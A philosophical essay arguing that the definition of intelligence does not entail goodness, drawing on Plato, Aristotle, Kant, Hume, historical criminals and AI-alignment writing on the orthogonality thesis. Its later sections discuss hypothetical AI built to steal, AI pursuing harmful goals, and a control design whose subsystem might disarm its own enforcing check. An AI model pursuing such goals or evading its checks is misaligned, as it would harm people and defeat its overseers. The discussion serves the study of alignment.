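# Does the definition of intelligence imply that intelligent systems are not necessarily good?

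## What the definition says and leaves out

In everyday use, intelligence means roughly the ability to learn things and put them to use. People apply the word to humans and animals, and for some decades they have applied it to machines too. Philosophers have long asked whether being intelligent makes a being good, and the development of artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question a practical one. If it did, AI developers could concentrate on making their systems more intelligent, and good behavior would follow. Giving everyone access to such systems would then seem an easy decision.

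A common argument that intelligent systems are not necessarily good starts from the dictionary definition of intelligence as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge. That definition includes nothing about good ends, and clever criminals seem to satisfy it. So, the argument goes, an intelligent machine need not be good, and spreading machine intelligence need not do good. The argument has several steps, and the first concerns wording.

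### The dictionary's wording

The definition, from the fourth edition of the American Heritage Dictionary (2000), is "The capacity to acquire and apply knowledge." *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists it second among 71 definitions. The dictionary's fifth edition, as reproduced on Wordnik, adds understanding but still specifies no purpose: "The ability to acquire, understand, and use knowledge." Merriam-Webster's *intelligence* entry includes the ability to apply knowledge "to manipulate one's environment" and gives shrewdness as a related sense, which if anything moves the meaning away from virtue.

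The definition describes intelligence as a capacity, and a capacity can go unused. A trained engineer who never builds a bridge is still able to build one. A being therefore counts as intelligent whatever it does, even if it does nothing. Aristotle made a related point about capacities in *Metaphysics*. Whoever can be well can also be ill, and whoever can build can also knock down. A person has both capacities at the same time, although the two outcomes cannot occur together. For that reason Aristotle rated the good exercise of a capacity above the capacity itself.

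The definition does not limit what "knowledge" can be about. The knowledge may be of chemistry, tax law, the floor plan of a bank or what frightens people. It may also be of right and wrong, if there is such a thing. Philosophers who think that enough knowledge would make an agent good can fairly point out that the definition does not exclude moral knowledge.

The word "apply" doesn't specify a purpose either. Aristotle again gives the standard example. Heat can only heat, but medical knowledge can produce both health and disease, because the same account explains health and its absence. He adds that this kind of knowledge is rather more about the positive side, in this case health. That is fair, since people organise and teach medicine to help the sick, but a poisoner can use the same knowledge to do harm.

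The fact that a definition leaves something out shows less than the argument may seem to need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes nominal definitions, which explain the meaning of a word, from real definitions, which state what the thing is. Lexicographers write nominal definitions, and chemists look for real ones. A dictionary entry only needs enough information for a reader to understand the word, and two dictionaries can choose different information and explain the word equally well. The thing can therefore have properties that the entry leaves out. For example, someone can know what "water" means without having heard of H₂O, yet on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's view, nothing could be water without being H₂O.

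Similarly, every intelligent being might be good even though the definition of intelligence doesn't include goodness. But under this definition, "an intelligent being that is not good" is not a contradiction in terms, unlike "a married bachelor". Anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees goodness therefore has to support that claim with something other than this definition.

### Seventy-one definitions

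It would be a weak argument that depended on one dictionary's choice of words, so it is worth knowing whether the American Heritage wording is unusual. Legg and Hutter's collection allows a rough check. It has 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. A count by what each definition has to do with value comes out like this:

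| What the definition mentions | Number | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| The moral, in order to exclude it | 1 | Burt |
| Value to a society or a culture | 2 | Stoddard, Gardner |
| Benefit to the possessor | 7 | Anastasi, Dearborn, Simonton, Sternberg, Thurstone (one of two), Warwick, the WordNet dictionary |
| None of these | 61 | the rest, including the American Heritage Dictionary |

The psychologist Cyril Burt called intelligence "a quality that is intellectual and not emotional or moral". His reason was that psychologists measuring a child's intelligence try to exclude the effects of zeal, interest and industry. This rule about measurement would make sense even if clever children turned out to be kinder than others, because a test of cleverness that gave marks for kindness couldn't be used to find out whether they were kinder.

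At the other end, the psychologist George Stoddard defined intelligence by seven features of the activities it makes possible: difficulty, complexity, abstractness, economy, adaptedness to a goal, social value and originality. Howard Gardner, known for the theory that people have several intelligences, defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". Of the definitions in the collection, these two come closest to requiring that intelligence serve good ends, but neither comes very close. If a culture valued raiding its neighbours, for example, a talent for planning raids would count as an intelligence under Gardner's definition.

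In the seven definitions that mention a benefit, the benefit is to whoever has the intelligence. Anne Anastasi wrote of survival and advancement within a culture, and Dean Simonton of adapting and thriving. Robert Sternberg preferred to talk about "successful intelligence", which is skill in getting whatever one wants in life, such as good grades or a place on a basketball team. Many of the other 61 definitions mention adapting to one's surroundings. Counting that as a benefit would add a dozen or more definitions to the seven, but it would not change the number that require morally good ends.

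A few of the 61 definitions contain words that sound evaluative, such as "appropriately", "properly" or "judgement". They sound less so where the authors explain them. James Albus, one of the AI researchers, defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and defined appropriate action as action that raises the probability of success. Ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, and none of the ten restricts what those can be. One of them is Legg and Hutter's own, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments.

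The American Heritage wording is therefore typical, but the tally shows no more than that. Legg and Hutter note that many dictionaries take their definitions from other dictionaries, so these are not 71 independent opinions. They also think it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one. Some philosophers want the definition to require good ends, and a count of definitions does not prove them wrong.

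Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises an objection to definitions of this type. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she lists five fallacies about AI, including the idea that intelligence can be characterised "purely", without the limitations, biases, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent. Mitchell points out that human learning depends on broad motives like curiosity, on strategies like watching where other people look, and on particular objectives like cooperation and imitation. If Mitchell is right, an account of how human intelligence works has to include some of what the dictionary definition leaves out. It does not follow that every intelligence needs the same motives, or that an intelligence that cooperates is good, since members of criminal gangs also cooperate.

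*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, recommends that people who disagree over a definition drop the disputed word and state what they mean by it. The claim that intelligent systems are not necessarily good then means that a system able to acquire and apply knowledge need not care about anyone's welfare. This is a claim about how that ability relates to concern for welfare, so a dictionary cannot settle it.

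### Three senses of "good"

The word "good" needs at least as much care. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright sorted its uses into groups in *The Varieties of Goodness*, and three of those groups matter here.

A person can be good at something, such as chess, running or carpentry. Von Wright called this technical goodness, an excellence that usually depends on natural talent and training. Something can also be good for a being when it promotes that being's welfare, as exercise promotes health. Finally, conduct and character can be morally good, as a kind act or a benevolent person is. People mean moral goodness when they ask whether intelligent systems are good. For a machine, the most important part of moral goodness is benevolence, which means caring about the welfare of others and being moved to act on it.

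Intelligence is closely tied to being good at things, and the Collins English Dictionary entry for *intelligence* includes the phrase "good mental capacity". But skill is not in itself morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives the example sentences "Jack is a good thief" and "Mack is a better thief than Jack", and nobody would read the second as praise of Mack's character. The meaning of "good" here depends on the noun that follows it, so calling Jack a good thief means only that he meets the standard for thieves well.

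Something can also be good for its possessor without being morally good, since what helps one person may hurt another. Still, the two are related. Von Wright held that moral goodness is not a basic form of goodness and proposed to define it in terms of what is beneficial, so that an act or intention is morally good because of its relation to the good of some being. He acknowledged that other philosophers consider moral goodness a separate form that resists definition.

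A thing can do people good without being morally good. To use von Wright's examples, medicine is good for the sick and manure is good for the soil, but neither is benevolent. An AI system that cared about nothing could be useful in the same way. The last step of the dictionary argument goes from "the machine need not be good" to "spreading it need not do good". That step moves from moral goodness to benefit, so it needs support beyond the definition of intelligence.

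### Three claims of different strength

People who say that intelligence and goodness are separate may have any of three claims in mind:

- the possibility claim: an intelligent system can fail to be good;
- the no-help claim: intelligence makes goodness no likelier, or in symbols $P(\text{good} \mid \text{more intelligent}) \le P(\text{good} \mid \text{less intelligent})$;
- the bad-tendency claim: intelligent systems tend to be bad, so that $P(\text{bad} \mid \text{intelligent}) > 1/2$.

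Some invented numbers illustrate how these claims differ. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 highly intelligent systems were good, compared with 500 out of 1,000 less intelligent ones. The possibility claim would be true, because of the ten exceptions, and the other two would be false. If 900 in each group were good, the no-help claim would also be true, but most intelligent systems would still be good. If only 100 of the highly intelligent systems and 50 of the less intelligent ones were good, intelligent systems would tend to be bad, even though intelligence doubled the chance of goodness.

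"Not necessarily good" means only that an intelligent system could fail to be good. Such a system need not be wicked, since one that is indifferent to everyone also fails to be good. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that AI vastly superior to humans in intellect might be very likely to have morally appropriate goals without having them necessarily. The thesis that intelligence can go with bad goals would still hold, but Dung adds that the worry about AI wiping out humanity would lose much of its force, so the possibility of bad goals should not be confused with their likelihood.

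The confusion is common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend the "orthogonality thesis" as a claim about what is possible, then use it as if it showed that friendly AI is improbable. The thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In a small poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Samples of that size prove little, and the essay concedes that respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean no strict logical implication. Still, the answers differ widely for a term that people use as if its meaning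 were settled. The reference article *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the AI Alignment Forum, says explicitly that the thesis asserts the existence of at least one possible agent of the relevant kind and makes no claim about every design.

A single argument can also slide from the modest claim to a stronger one. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) states the modest claim in its title, but its argument goes further. Fox and Shulman consider three ways in which greater intelligence might improve an AI's conduct (it might find good behaviour useful for its own purposes, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake) and conclude that these are insufficient, or unlikely to come about unless someone designs for them. "Unlikely" is a claim about probability, which needs evidence about how people build AI systems. Likewise,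 a study showing that more intelligent systems behave better on average would count against the claim that intelligence does not help, but would not affect the claim that intelligent systems are not necessarily good.

Another difficulty with the no-help claim is that it assumes somebody can tell which systems are more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a single scale for ranking them. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and a being may do well with some and badly with others. A single score would require someone to divide up the tasks, weight them and combine the results, and a different weighting that is about as plausible would give a very different score.

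They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form patterns that people do not see in one another. An image classifier that handles a huge range of pictures may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Humans have blind spots too, and optical illusions might look just as silly to a being that did not experience them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports the view that machines can exceed humans on some dimensions and still differ from them on others.

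The possibility claim doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. It is true if even one system acquires and applies knowledge well but lacks benevolence. The no-help claim is harder to settle, because it might hold for skill at chess and fail for skill at working out what other people feel. Combining those results into a single verdict on "intelligence" requires first deciding how much weight to give each skill.

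## The argument from intelligent criminals

Clever criminals give the dictionary argument most of its force. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge.
2. Some criminals acquire and apply knowledge well, so some criminals are intelligent.
3. Some of what these criminals do is seriously wrong, and a good person would not do it.
4. So some intelligent people are not good.
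5. So being intelligent does not guarantee being good.

Step 5 follows from step 4 because a guarantee can't have exceptions. In symbols, where $I$ means "is intelligent" and $G$ means "is good", $\exists x\,(Ix \land \neg Gx)$ contradicts $\forall x\,(Ix \to Gx)$. Whatever actually happens is possible, so step 4 also implies that an intelligent being can fail to be good. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps.

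As the example of water showed, a thing can have properties that its definition leaves out. People often leave the criminals out of the argument and conclude that goodness is optional because the definition of intelligence doesn't mention it, but that doesn't follow. School geometry shows how to find out whether such a property can vary.

### Why the definition is not enough

An equilateral triangle is a triangle with three equal sides. This definition doesn't mention angles, but it implies that the three angles are equal on a flat surface, because angles opposite equal sides are equal.

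A rhombus is defined as a four-sided figure with equal sides. This definition also leaves out angles, but the angles of a rhombus can vary. A square is a rhombus, and it is still a rhombus when pushed over to one side. The definition of an equilateral triangle is worded almost identically, so nobody could tell from the wording alone which figure has fixed angles. We need a proof to show that the triangle's angles are fixed, but one drawing of a leaning rhombus is enough to show that a rhombus's angles are not.

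A real intelligent criminal shows that someone can be intelligent without being good. An imaginary one is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks that intelligence brings goodness can dismiss an imagined villain as a confusion. People can believe they are picturing an equilateral triangle with one wide angle until they try to draw it, and they could be making a similar mistake when they imagine an intelligent villain.

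### Clever wrongdoers in Plato, Aristotle and Kant

The example dates back to Plato's *Republic*. In Paul Shorey's 1930s translation, Socrates asks Glaucon whether he has noticed how keenly "bad, but smart men" see whatever interests them. He says these men see well but use their sight for evil, so the sharper it is, the more harm they do. Benjamin Jowett translates this character as a "clever rogue".

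Socrates blames the direction of the soul's gaze, which the rogue's appetites for food and other pleasures pull downwards like lead weights. If someone had freed him from those weights in childhood, he would have seen higher things just as keenly. Education, on this account, redirects a person's sight rather than supplying it. The rogue clearly supports step 2, but Socrates also suggests that a person must have seen the good to act wisely, and the rogue never has. The passage is therefore compatible with Socrates' claim, in other dialogues, that nobody does wrong knowingly.

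Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates also observes that the same skill can serve opposite ends. The fighter who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and whoever knows how to guard against a disease also knows best how to spread it unnoticed. So if the just man is an expert at guarding money, he must also be an expert at stealing it. This embarrasses Polemarchus, who has been defending the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. He admits that he no longer knows what he meant. The absurd result is a reason to doubt that justice is a skill like the others, but not to doubt Socrates' observation about skills.

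In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), the same thought leads to a conclusion that neither speaker can accept. Hippias, a travelling teacher who has been contrasting the honest Achilles with the wily Odysseus, agrees that deceivers work by intelligence ("too much so", he adds) and know what they are doing. Socrates then argues that someone who wants to give only wrong answers to three times seven hundred needs to know that the right one is 2,100, since an ignorant liar might give it by accident. The person who is best at arithmetic is therefore also the most reliable liar about it. Similarly, a runner who goes slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster.

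This seems right so far, but Socrates also applies it to justice. If justice is a kind of power or knowledge, then the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good one. Hippias refuses to agree, and Socrates says he can't agree with himself either.

Aristotle explained in *Metaphysics* that the proof wrongly treats anyone who is able to deceive as a deceiver, when a deceiver is someone who is ready to deceive and fond of doing it. The proof also relies on a misleading comparison with limping. A man who limps on purpose is better off than one who cannot help it, but only because he is imitating a limp. If he were actually lame by choice, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same holds for character. The classicist Konstantinos Stefou defends the dialogue in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, arguing that it reaches a definite conclusion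 because the just man refuses to do injustice precisely when and because he does not want to. On either reading, being able to do something is different from wanting to, and the dictionary definition of intelligence covers only the ability.

Aristotle also had separate words for the two kinds of intelligence the argument might involve. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set, which amounts to instrumental intelligence. He praises it when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a correct view of what is worth pursuing. Because wickedness gives people a false view of what is worth pursuing, only a good person can be practically wise. A bad man can still be clever, and he may calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, although Aristotle thinks that what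 he gets is a great evil.

The capacity to acquire and apply knowledge looks much more like cleverness than like practical wisdom. Aristotle's clever bad man does lack an important piece of knowledge, namely what is worth aiming at, but the definition doesn't require anyone to know everything. A brilliant surgeon who knows nothing about tax law is still intelligent. People who use "intelligence" to mean practical wisdom will reject step 2, but that is a disagreement about what the word means, which no fact about criminals could settle.

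Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* opens with the stronger claim that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are desirable in many respects, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" in someone whose will is not good. Kant says the same of self-control and calm deliberation, because coolness makes a villain far more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes. Kant and Plato both think that ability makes a bad person more dangerous, but neither claims in these passages that ability made the person bad.

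### Three real cases

The philosophers mostly describe types of villain, so the argument still needs real examples. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions three in his essay on AI risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*: the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Kaczynski earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan in 1967 and taught at Berkeley before moving to Montana. His bombs killed three people and injured 23, and he evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. When federal agents arrested him at his cabin on April 3, 1996, they found bomb-making materials, a live bomb ready to mail and 40,000 pages of journals, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. Few people would deny that he could acquire and apply knowledge.

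Kaczynski's state of mind is harder to establish. In November 1997 his lawyers filed expert statements that he did not recognise his own mental illness. Prosecutors answered that his writings showed a desire for revenge on society (Los Angeles Times, *Diary Allegedly Says Kaczynski Planned to Kill*). A government psychiatrist submitted a journal entry as proof that he was not mentally ill (Associated Press, *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says*, 1997). In it, Kaczynski says that he intends to start killing people and predicts that the news media will portray him as a "sickie". A longer extract in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski's Journal* includes his remark that calling someone "sick" in such a context expresses a value judgment. The entry shows that he could anticipate how others would judge him, but it does not establish that he was mentally well. Both sides also had a stake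 in the question, since he faced execution if convicted.

A third account of Kaczynski's motives is political. In *20 Years Later. A Look Back at the Unabomber Manifesto*, Barnett reads the published manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists.

He is a different sort of example under each of these accounts. If he wanted revenge, he was an intelligent man who did not care what happened to his victims, so he clearly lacked benevolence. If he thought he was rescuing humanity from technology, someone who believes that knowledge makes people good can attribute the killings to a false belief. If he was ill, he may deserve less blame. Step 4 requires only that an intelligent man deliberately killed strangers, which is true in all three cases.

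Ivins is a less certain example. Amodei writes only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax attacks of 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. If he did it, his case is similar to that of a doctor who becomes a poisoner, because a researcher who studies defenses against biological weapons learns a good deal about how the weapons work.

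Aum Shinrikyo obtained the nerve gas sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. A group can acquire and apply knowledge, as a person can, but the members who provide its intelligence need not be the ones with bad aims. Those who understand chemistry may simply believe what a leader tells them. Aum is therefore better evidence about intelligent organisations than about intelligent individuals. Kaczynski worked alone, so his is the strongest of the three cases for step 4.

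### Objections

Criminals are rarely bad in every way. A burglar may be a devoted father. Socrates argues in the *Republic* that even a band of thieves would get nothing done if its members kept wronging one another, so a successful band must have some justice in it.

That seems right, and how much it matters depends on what we mean by "good". If one decent trait made a person good, nearly everyone would be good, possibly including Kaczynski. Nobody would be good if goodness required never doing wrong, and the argument's conclusion would then be true but trivial. Benevolence is a more sensible standard, and honour among thieves doesn't meet it. Aum's members may have been loyal to one another, but they still attacked the passengers on the subway. A lone bomber doesn't need even that much justice, since he has no accomplices to cooperate with.

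The word "criminal" raises another problem, because breaking the law is not the same as doing wrong. An Athenian court convicted Socrates and sentenced him to death, but few readers of Plato conclude that he was a bad man. Some great wrongs also never count as crimes. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus remarks that people call a man a thief if he steals a little but congratulate him if he enslaves a whole city.

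The argument still works if we replace "criminals" with "wrongdoers". Killing strangers with mail bombs or nerve gas is wrong on practically any moral view, whether or not it is illegal. A reader who doubts that there are moral truths can still accept a version with "benevolent" in place of "good", because whether some capable people are indifferent to the suffering they cause is a question of psychology.

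People also object that a criminal who ends up in prison can't have been so intelligent, but this objection doesn't apply to criminals who are never caught. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon similarly calls an unjust man who gets caught "a bungler". He compares the perfectly unjust man to a first-rate pilot or physician, who attempts only what is possible and can correct any mistake. If Glaucon is right, the cleverest wrongdoers are the ones nobody has caught.

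It is not very convincing about the criminals in prison either. A reference article from EBSCO notes that Kaczynski's writings led his brother to turn him in. The police had not tracked him down on their own. Making his writings public was a mistake from his point of view, but a grandmaster who loses a game can still play chess, and intelligence in the dictionary sense is a capacity that a person can have while still making occasional mistakes.

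A more serious version of the objection is that an intelligent person would see that crime doesn't pay. Consider someone who cares only about himself, and who gains $G$ from a crime if he gets away with it and loses $L$ if he is caught, which happens with probability $p$. On average the crime pays when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If getting away with a crime gains a person 10 and getting caught loses him 90, he benefits on average as long as his chance of getting caught is below one in ten. Intelligence helps him work this out, and sometimes the answer will keep him honest, but it also helps him lower his chance of getting caught.

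Glaucon imagines what happens when $p$ falls to zero. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would behave no better. The argument from intelligent criminals needs only the much weaker claim that a selfish man would behave this way.

A selfish person also does not become good just because dishonesty is too risky. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. Kant says the shopkeeper does this for his own advantage, not from duty. A very intelligent being could behave well for years for the same reason, as long as doing so benefited it.

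One last reply is that no wrongdoer is truly intelligent, because wrongdoing is a kind of stupidity. Someone who says this has replaced the definition in step 1, since they are no longer disputing what Kaczynski could learn or do. They need to argue for the new definition.

### From a few people to machines

Step 5 needs only one case, so the argument can't show how common such cases are. To estimate $P(\text{bad} \mid \text{intelligent})$, a researcher would have to count the intelligent people who never seriously harm anyone, and a list of notorious criminals includes none of them. People like Kaczynski are rare, as Amodei observes, and become huge stories because they are so unusual, which can make them seem more typical than they are. The list also omits wrongdoers who haven't been caught, which makes such people seem less common than they are. Crime statistics are a better guide than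 famous names, though they also miss undetected wrongdoers.

Kaczynski's case shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in every being, but it leaves open whether intelligence guarantees goodness in machines. Similarly, a rhombus that isn't a square shows that equal sides don't guarantee equal angles in every polygon, even though they do in triangles.

There are reasons to expect machines to differ from people here, but the differences could make them either better or worse. Socrates blamed the rogue's appetites for food and pleasure, and prosecutors blamed Kaczynski's desire for revenge. A machine might have no such motives. It might also lack the sympathy, upbringing and fear of prison that keep most clever people from crime. Extending the conclusion to machines requires either an argument that covers all kinds of minds or an example of a machine that is intelligent but not good.

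## The case that a machine could pair high intelligence with any goal

Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument meant to cover all kinds of minds. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost every point on the graph corresponds to a possible agent. For example, a machine with little intelligence could aim to cure disease, and a highly intelligent one could aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

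Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A planner works out what each available action would lead to, ranks the results by how well they fit the goal, and picks the action with the best result. The planner can rank results by any goal. For example, a route planner finds the quickest way to a bank by the same method whether the driver wants to open an account or rob it.

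This sense of "intelligence" is narrower than the dictionary's, which doesn't mention goals. But a machine has to acquire and apply knowledge to predict and plan well, so a machine with great instrumental intelligence and no benevolence would also be an example for the dictionary argument.

Many people find such a machine hard to believe in. Bostrom thinks this is because the only highly intelligent minds they have met are human, and human minds are all much alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Even an alien, if it had evolved, would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call the supposed connection between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism". Anthropomorphism may explain why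 people expect a connection, but that doesn't show there isn't one.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason serves desire. In his view, people use beliefs to work out how to get what they want, but a belief on its own does not move anyone to act. Someone who learns that a berry is poisonous will leave it alone if they want to live, and may pick it if they want to poison a rival. So even if a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe that kindness is good, as a critic might argue, Hume's view implies that this belief alone would not make it kind.

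Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right, but Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on him. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A highly intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs. Or engineers might build a system that steers effectively towards a result even though nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Never forming those beliefs seems the hardest of these possibilities to accept for a machine that knows more than we do about everything else, but Dung replies that such a machine could be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care about the answers.

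Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible desires. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals, but they are using "intelligence" in a different sense from Bostrom's.

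### A formula that leaves the goal open

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of skill at achieving goals into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, considered as a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, the rule assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next.
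- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a hospital ward. It is also a rule, which assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
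- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the weighted sum of the agent's results across all the environments, and Legg and Hutter call it the agent's universal intelligence.

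Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The sum covers every environment because intelligence is supposed to be general. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it could only play chess. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

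The formula puts no limit on what the rewards are for. For example, two environments could simulate the same hospital ward, with the same drugs and the same 1,000 patients, who arrive one after another and either recover or die. The cure environment gives the agent a reward of 1/1,000 for every patient who recovers, while the poison environment gives it the same reward for every patient who dies.

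Suppose the shortest program for the cure environment has 5,000 bits, one of which records the outcome that earns the reward. Flipping that bit produces a program of the same length for the poison environment. If there is no shorter one, both environments have the weight $2^{-5000}$. On a different reference computer the swap might need a longer instruction. If it takes $c$ extra bits to turn either program into the other, then

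$$2^{-c} \le \frac{2^{-K(\mu_{\text{poison}})}}{2^{-K(\mu_{\text{cure}})}} \le 2^{c}.$$

With $c = 2$, poisoning would have at least a quarter of the weight of curing. That is close to equal on a scale where a ward that takes 100 more bits to describe has its weight divided by $2^{100}$.

Some invented results for four agents show what the formula does with these two environments:

| Agent | Reward in cure environment | Reward in poison environment | Sum |
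|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out what earns reward and does it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Always tries to cure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Always tries to poison | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Picks drugs at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The devoted doctor scores no higher than the devoted poisoner, which fits Bostrom's thesis. But the doctor also scores no higher than the agent that picks drugs at random, which is odd, since the doctor knows a great deal of medicine. This happens because every patient either recovers or dies, so any agent that behaves the same way in both wards gets a total score of exactly 1, and an agent that refuses to poison people loses as many points as one that doesn't know how.

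This happens because Legg and Hutter take the reward from the environment and assume that the agent is trying to get it. They did so because an agent with a built-in goal could be tested only on that goal, whereas rewards can direct an agent to any task, much as treats direct a dog. They acknowledge that this fixes the agent's goal in one sense, because it always aims at reward. The formula therefore shows that one skill can serve opposite ends, as Socrates said of the fighter and the guard, but not that a highly skilled agent could pursue poisoning, or anything else, for its own sake.

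### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to fill that gap. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a restricted version in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He sets aside the debate about moral truth and treats the question as a mainly empirical one about which motivations engineers could put into a machine.

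Armstrong starts with agents that exist only in theory. Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on the formula above. No computer can run it, but it would pursue any measurable goal that someone tied to its reward. Armstrong then imagines a being with AIXI's resources that wants to design a real-world machine with the same goal as its own. If this being could succeed, a real machine with that goal is possible, even though the being itself is impossible.

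Anyone who disagrees has to name a goal for which the design must fail. They also have to claim that a highly motivated human society with a million years and enormous resources couldn't build an efficient machine with that goal. Since a society can count as an agent too, they even have to claim that it couldn't organise itself to pursue the goal effectively. This last claim is very hard to believe about conquest or theft, which societies have pursued quite effectively.

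Armstrong offers several ways to build a machine of roughly human intelligence with a given goal. Some designs keep the goal in a separate component called a utility function, which scores each outcome, and programmers could simply replace it. For designs without such a component, he points to the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and argues that if a person has had a goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with the same goal.

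To go beyond human motives, Armstrong gives the example of a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. Programmers could build the gunman and the hostage into one machine. The gunman would be a simple routine that checks progress towards the goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. This seems less secure than swapping a utility function, because an intelligent hostage might look for a way to disarm the gunman. Armstrong answers that a hostage anything like a human would soon adopt the gunman's goals as its own.

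He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superhuman machines, because people would have to create them through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might produce only machines with certain goals. He distinguishes the incompleteness view, on which no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories, from the convergence view, on which all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

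Armstrong's main reply to convergence is that designers would resist it. A gang that built a superintelligent AI to steal would do everything it could to stop the AI from becoming honest, and convergence implies that the gang would always fail. Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the best one. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to hold that nobody could build an oracle.

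Armstrong admits that his reply works less well against incompleteness. But unless incompleteness rules out every bad goal, it doesn't support the view that intelligent machines must be good, and it is hard to see why it would rule them all out. He also says his arguments don't prove his thesis for machines that people could build. For those, he claims only that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

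### Could a machine become benevolent by itself?

A machine that starts with an indifferent goal might still become benevolent as it grows more intelligent. Fox and Shulman considered three ways this could happen and found none of them reliable.

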